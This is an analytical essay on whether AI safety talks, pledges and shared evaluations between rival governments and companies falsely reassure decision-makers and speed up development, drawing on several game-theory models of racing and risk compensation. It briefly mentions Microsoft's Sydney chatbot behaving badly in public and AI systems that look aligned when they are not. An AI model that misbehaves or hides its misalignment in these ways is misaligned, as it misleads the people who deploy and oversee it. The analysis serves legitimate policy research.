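# False Reassurance from AI Safety Dialogue and Its Effect on Racing

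## The argument and the steps it depends on

The countries and companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with one another but also talk about the dangers. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. That September, six American companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). A few months earlier, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had set out a shared research agenda, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Alibaba and Huawei. None of these arrangements puts a binding limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

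"Safety dialogue" means talks, joint statements, pledges and shared evaluations between competitors about AI risk that do not limit the speed of development. In a shared evaluation, a rival, a joint body or an outside assessor tests an AI model, and the results are passed between the parties. Racing means developing or deploying AI faster than a developer would if no rival could get there first. Pacing means holding back capability development so that safety work can keep up.

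The worry is that safety dialogue makes people feel safer than it makes them, and that they race harder because of it. The Cold War had its own version, the lulling hypothesis, which held that arms control agreements made publics or governments complacent. Applied to AI, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Competitors hold a safety dialogue.
2. The dialogue lowers perceived risk among people who can affect the speed of development.
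3. Because of that, those people speed up, or resist limits they would otherwise have accepted.
4. Actual risk ends up higher than it would have been without the dialogue.

Actual risk is the real probability of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Perceived risk is the probability a decision-maker acts on. The conclusion needs all four claims, so moderate doubts about each can make the whole argument doubtful. Someone who accepts that talks occur, and gives each later claim a 70 per cent chance if the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a one in three chance of being true.

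### Warranted and false reassurance

Suppose better brakes cut a driver's chance of crashing over a year from 4 per cent to 2 per cent at their usual speed. The driver notices and starts taking wet corners faster. This is risk compensation, which means behaving more dangerously because an activity is, or seems, safer. The offset is the share of the safety gain that the riskier behaviour uses up. If the faster driving raises the chance of a crash to 3 per cent, the offset is 50 per cent. If it raises the chance to 5 per cent, the offset is 150 per cent, and the driver would have been safer with the old brakes.

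The driver's reassurance is warranted if the fall in perceived risk matches the fall in actual risk at the old speed. It is false if the garage only changed the brake fluid and the driver still believes the risk fell by the full two points. Similarly, a commenter on Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on safety work and AI companies, compared projects to greenwashing when their perceived benefit far exceeds their real benefit.

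Two related ideas, moral hazard and crowding out, are easily confused with this one. Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to nineteenth-century insurance and gives the example of an owner who skips expensive fire protection because the building is insured. An AI company that profits from speed while the rest of the world bears most of the danger has a moral hazard problem whether or not it talks to its rivals. Crowding out is doing less about a danger because another measure already seems to address it, as when a driver puts off replacing worn tyres because the brakes are new. Another example would be a legislature that shelves an auditing bill because companies have signed a pledge. Crowding out matters for the argument because it is one way of resisting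 limits.

Risk compensation can occur even when people judge the risk correctly. A driver who knows exactly how good the new brakes are may still choose to go faster, and Trammell's essay describes a model in which a fully informed company more than cancels out a safety improvement. So the fourth claim could be true even where the reassurance was warranted. When the reassurance is false, there is little or no safety gain to offset the change in behaviour.

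### How each claim could fail

Sometimes no dialogue takes place, and this is the easiest step of the argument to check. A US-China meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In October 2026 the American president rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The argument would also not apply to talks that produced enforceable limits on the speed of AI development, since those limits could outweigh any false reassurance. Such limits seem unlikely for now. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, and Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) treats binding agreements as a bonus.

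The claim about perception is much harder to test. The best evidence would be private estimates of the danger from the same people before and after a dialogue. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a leader at a summit has reasons to sound calm. The Singapore Consensus does aim to build confidence. Its summary describes uncertainty about safety as an obstacle to adoption and expresses hope for policies that let everyone embrace general-purpose AI "safely and with confidence". But the same document reports that biochemical misuse capabilities have passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, and that people can consistently get round the safeguards. The conclusion alone might reassure a minister, but the whole document probably would not.

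False reassurance also requires a measure that does less than it seems to. Company safety policies are a plausible example. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's policy on severe risks for letting the chief executive override safety recommendations, and argues that readers who take such policies at face value miss the difference between what developers claim and what they concretely commit to. This shows that the policy commits OpenAI to less than it appears to, but not that anyone with power over development took it at face value, which the second claim depends on.

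Reassurance can change behaviour only if fear was holding someone back. Another commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that AI developers currently show it. If they are already going as fast as they can, lowering perceived risk won't speed them up. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint had a good chance of appearing later, as systems become more dangerous. The second half of the third claim, resisting limits, is therefore more plausible today than the first, because a company that cannot accelerate much now could still refuse to slow down in two years' time.

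People might also respond to something other than danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that the main reason was falling behind. If real decision-makers mostly watch the gap to their rivals, changing their view of the danger will have little effect on what they do. But in a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, the level of risk does matter, since low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Good field evidence for the third claim would be a launch brought forward, a test cut short or a bill dropped, with internal records that give the dialogue as the reason. Finding the same change at companies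 that took no part in the dialogue would count against the claim.

The claim about the final level of risk depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the dialogue, which nobody can observe. A dialogue may improve safety directly, so the claim holds only if faster development adds more risk than that improvement removes. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, so any test must rely on proxies (time spent on testing, incidents, safeguards in place) and on offsets from fields where accidents are common enough to count.

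A dialogue could also raise actual risk without reassuring anyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists four dangers of cooperation: it could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, help a rival's strategic capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile party opportunities to do harm. These dangers come from the transfer of knowledge and access, so evidence for them is not evidence for the four-step argument, even though the outcome would look similar.

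### Who might feel reassured

"People who can affect the speed of development" covers at least five groups, and a dialogue could affect them differently.

Heads of government decide how hard to push their own industry, how much to spend, and whether to seek limits with a rival. Reassurance is more likely to lead a president to give those limits lower priority than to order anything new.

Company leaders have the most direct control, because they set release dates and divide computing power between capability and safety. But fear also seems to restrain them least. Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, when he warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

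Staff can object to a launch, slow it down, resign or go to outsiders. If a pledge persuades them that their employer is managing the risks, it could remove a check on launches that few people outside the company see. This effect would be hard to detect because it consists mostly of staff not raising concerns they otherwise would have.

Legislators can impose limits, and they often rely on other people's judgement. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), a study of how American presidents get arms treaties approved, assumes that most members of Congress know less than the president about a treaty and look to specialist colleagues for a signal that it is safe. If legislators treat AI the same way, a dialogue only has to reassure a few trusted specialists for that reassurance to spread to their colleagues.

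The public affects the speed of AI development indirectly, through elections and campaigns. It may not follow the details of an agreement. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on the New START nuclear treaty, in which 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. If the public were reassured, it would be by the headline. That could still matter to a movement such as Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Team Human launched at about the time of the White House Accord.

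Dialogue can affect participants and observers in opposite ways. Officials who attend a technical briefing on dangerous capabilities may leave more worried, while observers see only signs of cooperation and feel reassured. A survey of participants would then miss the false reassurance among observers.

### Other ways that talks and racing go together

If two rivals hold talks and development then speeds up, one explanation is the mechanism in the four-step argument, in which the talks leave the people who decide on speed sincerely but falsely reassured. Two other explanations also connect the talks to the racing, but neither requires those people to have misjudged the danger.

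One is cover, which means knowingly using talks to deflect pressure while continuing to race. Ford and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, observe that governments have long used negotiations to make a point to third parties, and sometimes to manipulate or deceive. AI talks already attract this kind of suspicion. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some in China argue that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would first strengthen its governance at home instead of racing ahead at full speed. Cover often depends on falsely reassuring someone else, such as a legislature that the talks persuade to wait. But it can also work without false reassurance, because a critic who sees through the talks may still find it awkward to demand action while they are going on.

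The other is the need to win support at home. Kreps and colleagues argue that presidents with a dovish reputation must win the endorsement of hawks, usually by spending more on weapons the treaty doesn't limit. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Such a bargain doesn't require anyone to believe the world has become safer, and the hawks presumably believe it has become more dangerous. The comparison with AI is loose, because a dialogue that produces no treaty needs no Senate vote, but a president might still have to promise faster domestic AI development to make talks with a rival acceptable.

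The null case is that the racing would have happened anyway, and considerable evidence supports it. Axios reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, and described companies loosening safeguards under pressure from rivals. Official US-China engagement on AI safety was then in the middle of a two-year halt, so such dialogue cannot have been the cause. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the fiercest pressure on Silicon Valley companies comes from one another. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, adding firms is enough to make each one shift resources from safety to speed.

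The four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Private view of the danger among those who set the pace | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere false comfort | Falls after the dialogue | Plans that change afterwards, with lower danger as the stated reason |
| Cover | Stays the same | Existing plans carried on, with the talks as an answer to critics |
| Concessions to hawks | Stays the same | New programmes promised in return for support |
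| Null case | Could go either way | The same acceleration before the talks, or among those who stayed out |

In practice, governments will probably have mixed motives for AI safety dialogue. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A government can want both safer AI and a lead over its rival, and send one delegation to work on both.

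### The case that dialogue slows racing

The strongest opposing view disputes that dialogue is mainly comforting. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing or guardrails will assume the worst, that their rival has given up on safety in a reckless race for the most powerful system. That belief gives them a reason to race. Talks can weaken it without either side having to trust the other's promises, because a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

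"Reassurance" is ambiguous here because a dialogue could calm fear of the technology, which gives people a reason to hold back, or fear of the rival, which gives them a reason to hurry. The four-step argument needs dialogue to calm fear of the technology. A dialogue that calms only fear of the rival should slow the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, offers some support for both sides. In its model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology, highly adversarial competitors are more willing to cut corners, which favours Sheehan. But the paper also finds that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the technology safer. The two fears are hard to separate in practice, because news that a rival tests its models carefully makes the rival look less reckless and also makes a catastrophe look less likely.

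Dialogue may also spread alarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is dangerous even for its winner, so cooperation and international regulation become realistic once the leading nations understand the risks. On that view, talks spread that understanding. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that laboratory leaders in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI, while official talks were resuming. The timing does not show that the talks caused this, but it fits poorly with the claim that dialogue spreads calm.

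Climate policy offers a parallel. Jebari and colleagues point out that a sea wall might make people worry less about emissions, or might remind them every day that the sea is rising. In *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, Reynolds finds that the general evidence that protection makes people worry less is inconclusive, and that the early evidence on climate engineering (large technical interventions in the climate) is compatible with the opposite effect.

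This opposing view faces a difficulty, because alarm can spread only if people believe the warning. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two competing laboratories each hold private evidence about a coming danger and decide whether to share it. Each has a motive to exaggerate, since a frightened competitor slows down, so even a sound warning can look like manipulation and lead to no joint action. The same distrust would make negotiators harder to reassure falsely, since they have good reason to discount a rival's claim to be careful. Legislators and the public have less reason to discount such claims, because they hear about the talks mainly from their own government.

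## Models of how lower perceived risk leads to faster development

An illustration with invented numbers shows how lower perceived risk can turn into more speed and then into more danger. Suppose a developer chooses its speed, x. Every unit of speed earns it 10 points, but going faster gets steadily harder, which costs it x²/2. Every unit also adds a probability q of a disaster that would cost the developer 100 points. The developer picks the speed that maximises

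10x − x²/2 − 100qx

and the answer is x = 10 − 100q. The total risk of disaster is the speed multiplied by the true hazard per unit of speed.

If the developer knows that the hazard is 0.04, it chooses a speed of 6 and the risk is 24 per cent. A new safety technique then cuts the hazard to 0.03. At the old speed the risk would fall to 18 per cent, but the developer speeds up to 7, so the risk falls only to 21 per cent. The extra speed offsets 50 per cent of the reduction.

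If a dialogue leads the developer to believe the hazard is 0.03 when it is still 0.04, the developer also speeds up to 7, and the risk rises to 28 per cent. The true hazard would have to fall to about 0.034 to bring the risk back to 24 per cent at that speed. The developer can therefore overestimate the benefits of a dialogue somewhat without raising the risk, as long as, in this example, a little over half of the perceived improvement is real.

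The developer has little reason to look for its mistake, because false reassurance lowers its own expected payoff only from 18 points to 17.5. It gains almost as much from the extra speed as it loses from the extra danger. Everyone else faces a disaster risk four percentage points higher and may get none of the gain.

The result also depends on how much the danger was already slowing the developer, which would choose a speed of 10 if there were no danger. When the hazard halves from 0.01 to 0.005, the developer speeds up only from 9 to 9.5 and keeps about 94 per cent of the safety gain. But when the hazard falls from 0.08 to 0.06, the developer doubles its speed from 2 to 4, and the total risk rises from 16 to 24 per cent even though the developer judged the danger correctly both times.

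### A single lab

Philip Trammell published *Notes on risk compensation* on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024. It describes one lab with no rivals, so the lab is not racing in the strict sense, and any increase in its speed comes only from the change in safety.

People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The probability that everyone survives is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718, so it falls as capabilities grow and rises with safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. The constant k is how much better the people at the lab think life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

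e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

and its best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is smaller than k. Once the lab deploys, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, that probability is about 37 per cent however much safety work is done, because the lab raises C in exact proportion. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, safety work lowers the odds of survival. Safety work raises the odds only if the lab thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe.

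The table applies the formulas to k = 1. It also covers a lab that gains nothing from raising C beyond 3.

| Safety work (S) | C, no ceiling | Survival | C, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Trammell explains how safety work can backfire by comparing the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, the shopper may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, doubling safety work in the model lets the lab double its capability at the same odds of survival, but a lab with a positive k more than doubles it, so its odds fall. Labs can cancel out the benefit of safety work even without the exponential formula. In reply to a commenter, Trammell tried a different survival curve with k at zero, and the odds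 of survival stayed at two thirds however much safety work people did.

The result reverses at the ceiling. Once the lab has all the capability it can use, more safety work no longer speeds up development, so survival becomes more likely. Trammell's example is aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements increased the number of accidents because they led more people to fly. Later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because passengers gain little from flying more recklessly.

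If a lab has fixed its plans before the safety work arrives, the work lowers risk with no offset. The model assumes that labs make their plans after the work arrives. Trammell thinks reality is a mixture of the two, with labs responding after a delay. Partly for this reason, and partly because ceilings are common, Trammell expects the offset usually to be partial. But the delay also makes the offset hard to detect, since a lab might respond to this year's safety work in a release two years away.

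### Misjudging the danger

The essay also considers labs that misjudge the odds. A lab that always acts as if people had done twice as much safety work as they really have chooses C = 2S − k, which is more dangerous at every level of S. But this constant exaggeration doesn't change whether further safety work helps or harms. The offset grows when the lab overestimates how much each additional measure achieves, and shrinks when the lab underestimates it.

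For safety dialogue, the important error is overestimating the new measure. In the table, the lab with S at 2 has survival at 61 per cent. If its safety work doubles, the lab increases its capabilities and survival falls to 47 per cent. If talks only convince the lab that its safety work has doubled, it increases its capabilities by the same amount and survival falls to 22 per cent. A lab already at its ceiling wouldn't respond in either case.

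The commenter on the essay who doubted that AI developers are currently holding back also gave a reason to think dialogue could help in the cases where compensation is strongest. If several developers are holding back, the greatest danger comes from the least worried one. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one over-confident developer presses ahead. Talks that narrow disagreement could therefore lower the risk even if they made the average participant slightly less worried.

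In Trammell's model, the lab knows the odds and accepts a lower chance of survival because it expects to gain more from the technology. Anyone who shared its values would approve, so the result doesn't by itself show that compensation is bad. Compensation is a problem only if the lab is mistaken about the danger or ignores harm to other people.

### The dangerous valley

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) focus on harm to other people. They consider alignment, which is how closely an AI system acts as its developer intended. A very poorly aligned system is too dangerous for even a selfish developer to deploy, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everybody. They call the range in between a dangerous valley, where deployment is worth the risk to the developer but not to society. Work that improves alignment only enough to bring a system into this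 valley makes a large accident more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment gives the developer a benefit of 10 points and nobody else any, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 points for the developer and 1,000 for society as a whole. The developer deploys if the risk is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 1 per cent. If the risk falls from 12 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer deploys a system that it would otherwise have held back.

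Guest and colleagues apply the same reasoning to anyone who influences the decision, including regulators, other researchers and the public. They also point out that a valley can come earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a model. Both points matter for safety dialogue. For example, a regulator who hears of a successful joint evaluation might stop objecting to a system that is safer than before but still too dangerous.

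The developer in the dangerous valley can see the danger accurately, although Guest and colleagues note that it could also enter the valley unwittingly. They treat mistaken confidence separately, as the "false sense of security" problem, which is much closer to false reassurance. It can arise because a system looks aligned when it isn't, because techniques that work on today's systems fail on more capable ones, or because companies do safety work mainly for appearances. They list this problem above the dangerous valley in a rough order of expected harm, though they say they did not try to rank the problems rigorously.

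Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public. They think Microsoft could have used existing techniques to make the misbehaviour less blatant, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm, whereas a smoother launch might have created unwarranted confidence in later systems. This is a plausible reading of one case, but the argument becomes awkward if taken too far, since it can imply that a visible failure is a benefit. Guest and colleagues don't take it that far, and they consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that institutions can manage all the problems they describe.

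### Two rival states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds a competitor. Two states want to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 can deploy safely, which gives states a reason to wait.

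The winner gets a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives both states −1. The loser's payoff is between the two, and the paper calls the size of that loss enmity. Losing to the rival is about a third as bad as a disaster when enmity is 0.3, and almost as bad when enmity is close to 1. The model leaves out states that would rather share a disaster than lose.

One of the worked cases starts with one state ahead and sets enmity at 0.3. What each state does depends on how dangerous its most powerful version is:

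- If the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent per attempt, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can stay out because deploying is too risky for it.
- Above about 20 per cent, the leader can afford to wait as well, and if the other state catches up they both deploy the weaker version.

A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 per cent to 16 per cent therefore removes all of this restraint, which can greatly increase the total risk. If the states are level with each other and both deploy the weaker version, the paper's parameter values imply a chance of disaster of about 9 per cent over the whole race. If both deploy a powerful version that carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance is about 21 per cent. The powerful version's risk would have to fall to about 8 per cent for the race to be as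 safe as it was with the weaker version.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that improving the most powerful version reliably lowers total risk only when both states would deploy it anyway. They give autonomous weapons as a possible example of a case where improvements might not lower the risk. Major militaries have held back from weapons with no human in the loop because they fear horrific mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade them that the remaining danger is acceptable.

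Compensation is a smaller worry between bitter enemies. When losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, a state deploys its most powerful version of the technology even if it is very dangerous. A safety improvement then has little restraint to remove, so such enemies benefit from almost any improvement. With the same parameter values, restraint between two evenly matched states becomes possible at a risk of about 21 per cent if enmity is 0.3 and about 34 per cent if it is 0.6.

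More enmity still isn't desirable, because in the model it never lowers the total risk and often raises it. Friendlier rivals start out safer, so they have more to lose from a small improvement that encourages them to deploy.

These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour, which may be optimistic. Stafford and colleagues find similar results with more than two competitors, and when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it.

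### Competing companies

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a related but less pessimistic model by some of the same researchers. It opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The app lets users set up two versions of a competition and compare the results.

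In the model, companies choose from a range of systems, and the more capable ones are less safe. A safety breakthrough makes every system in that range safer, but companies then move towards more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can use up the whole safety gain. This movement stops at the performance boundary, where more capability is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Companies at the boundary can't respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, so the improvements reduce risk. If companies start well short of the boundary, an improvement may have to be large to bring any net benefit.

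According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, a safety improvement can raise total risk in this model only if it works at every level of capability and a particular formula decides who wins. The group calls that outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice" and considers a large or complete offset of the safety benefit much more plausible.

In all the models, competitors who are holding back can respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, but the models differ on how often this makes matters worse overall. It can do so in *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly because states can only deploy fully, partially or not at all, so a tiny change in risk can cause a big jump in behaviour. Real developers can adjust release dates, safeguards and the number of users by degrees, so their response is more likely to offset part of the safety gain than to outweigh it. Outweighing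 it is more plausible when a choice is all or nothing, such as whether to start a dangerous training run.

### What the models imply for the United States and China

Applying this to the United States and China requires a judgement about how much each country fears losing, and whether either is holding back.

There is good evidence of high enmity between the United States and China. Stafford and colleagues describe American restrictions on chip exports in 2022 and heavy Chinese state investment in domestic chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warning that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If both governments think this way and are already developing AI as fast as they can, false reassurance would do little to speed them up, and sharing real safety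 techniques should lower the risk.

But governments can be hostile to each other without racing to build the most dangerous systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes the common American view that the United States and China are already racing towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It finds that China, at least in public, isn't clearly talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. If that is right, China may resemble the state in the model that is behind and stays out of the race. Lower perceived risk could then lead China to join, and the United States might respond by taking more risks.

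*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to another possibility, that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Fear of the United States would then cause the acceleration, and talks that reduced this fear could help prevent it. The models allow for both possibilities, and which matters more depends on whether China is holding back because of the danger or because it doesn't believe anyone is racing.

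Trammell also tentatively suggests that people in the richer country may value life without advanced AI more highly, which means a higher k. All else equal, safety work on American systems would then cause more compensation than the same work on Chinese ones. But he adds that the comparison reverses if the relevant decision-makers in China have more to lose than their American counterparts.

Talks may also reveal how far one side is ahead of the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states that may or may not know each other's capabilities. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, openness about capabilities makes the race safer unless a small lead is enough to decide it. A briefing on dangerous capabilities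 could therefore change the speed of development even if nobody's view of the danger changed, and an observer could easily mistake this effect for false reassurance.

The American side also includes more than one actor. Companies decide on most releases, and a company executive presumably considers losing to a competitor much less bad than a global catastrophe. In the two-state model, this is low enmity, where a safety improvement is most likely to cause compensation if there is any restraint to remove. Competition between American companies may therefore be a better place to look for the effect than competition between the two governments.

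### From safety gains to talk

In most of these models, the technology really becomes safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states know the exact risk of every option, so false reassurance cannot occur. Trammell allows for mistakes but doesn't discuss dialogue. Applying the models to talks, pledges or joint statements is an inference.

Part of that inference is fairly secure because people can act only on the danger they perceive, an assumption Roussel and colleagues also make in their model of states deciding whether to pause. If talks lower perceived risk, a developer should respond as it would to a real safety improvement that appeared equally large. Empty reassurance is therefore always worse than a real safety gain that lowers perceived risk by the same amount.

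However, the models give no reason to think that talks lower perceived risk. A fully rational state would ignore a joint statement that contained no information about the technology. Only evidence about real people can show whether decision-makers give talks more weight than they deserve.

A dialogue might also reduce enmity. In the two-state model, this can make disaster less likely, but the benefit can disappear if the dialogue also makes the states less afraid of the technology. Suppose two states are level, with an enmity of 0.6, and the powerful version carries a 30 per cent risk. They both deploy it, and the chance of disaster over the whole race is about 32 per cent. If talks reduce enmity to 0.3 without changing the states' view of the technology, both can deploy the weaker version instead, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent. But if the same talks also wrongly convince them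 that the powerful version carries only a 15 per cent risk, they deploy it, and the chance of disaster returns to about 32 per cent.

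## Models of when fear of a shared disaster slows a race

Competitors who would all lose everything in a disaster have a common interest in going slowly, even if they don't trust each other. Several recent models describe when that interest is strong enough to slow a race.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. But each company may still worry that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government intervention.

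### Racing, pacing or either

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

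Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit its rival gains lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace along the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, which is worth the danger only if the hazard is lower than that. A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different comparison, because slowing to the speed of safety alone would cost it (1 − g)α in profit growth.

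These two quantities are the cutoffs between three regions. One of the worked examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, then:

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm gains by leaving on its own.
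- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the rival is not.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing. With a hazard of 0.9, firms that start level expect about 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.34 from racing. But a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival and is safer only temporarily.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern for two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Both pause when the perceived cost of losing control is high enough, and both race when it is low. In between, there can be a range of costs at which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. They also find that the leading state may pause out of fear while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

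### What a false belief would do

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard, so false reassurance has to be added to its model. Suppose the true hazard is 1.2 and talks convince both firms that it is 0.4. Accurate beliefs would have supported pacing, which carries no risk in the model. With the false belief, the firms race, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. If the talks had lowered the perceived hazard only to 1.1, the firms could still have paced, because false reassurance does harm in this model only when it pushes the perceived hazard below a cutoff.

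If one firm mistakenly puts the hazard below the lower cutoff, it prefers racing forever to pacing forever, whatever its rival does. The danger depends only on whichever firm is ahead, so a better-informed rival can't keep the frontier at the threshold by slowing down.

Correcting the mistake later may not help either. If safety is far behind, the firms keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while staying exposed to danger from the systems they already have. After two years of false reassurance, safety could therefore be so far behind that accurate beliefs would no longer restore pacing.

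Pacing in the middle region is also vulnerable because AI companies have more capable models internally than the ones they release. A firm can race in secret and gain a lead before its next release reveals it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives in this region only if the delay in detecting racing is short. With the values above, their formula implies that lowering the perceived hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest tolerable delay by about 85 per cent. Pacing is still possible at 0.6, but it needs much better monitoring. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay. A shared evaluation of unreleased models could therefore support pacing even if it also made people somewhat less afraid.

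### Two kinds of safety progress

Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, one cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. Firms that pace can now move at 90 per cent of full speed, so they gain little by racing. In Trammell's model, by contrast, more safety work can leave a lab in greater danger.

The two results in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concern different kinds of safety gain. Faster safety progress raises the speed at which firms can develop without danger. A measure that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, such as a better way to contain a failing system, instead lowers the hazard and so favours racing. The model therefore includes a form of risk compensation, but not for all safety work. However, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium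 even when safety progresses almost as fast as firms can develop.

A false belief about the speed of safety progress would do harm that is harder to notice. Suppose safety advances at 0.5, but a dialogue persuades both firms that it advances at 0.9. They then pace at 0.9, believing they are on the threshold, while steadily moving further above it. Neither firm would think it was racing. A joint statement about progress in safety research could therefore mislead people as badly as one about how small the danger is.

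### Stopping when a rival might not

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race between two firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race never goes past the level at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. A firm that reaches this level can safely stop, because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

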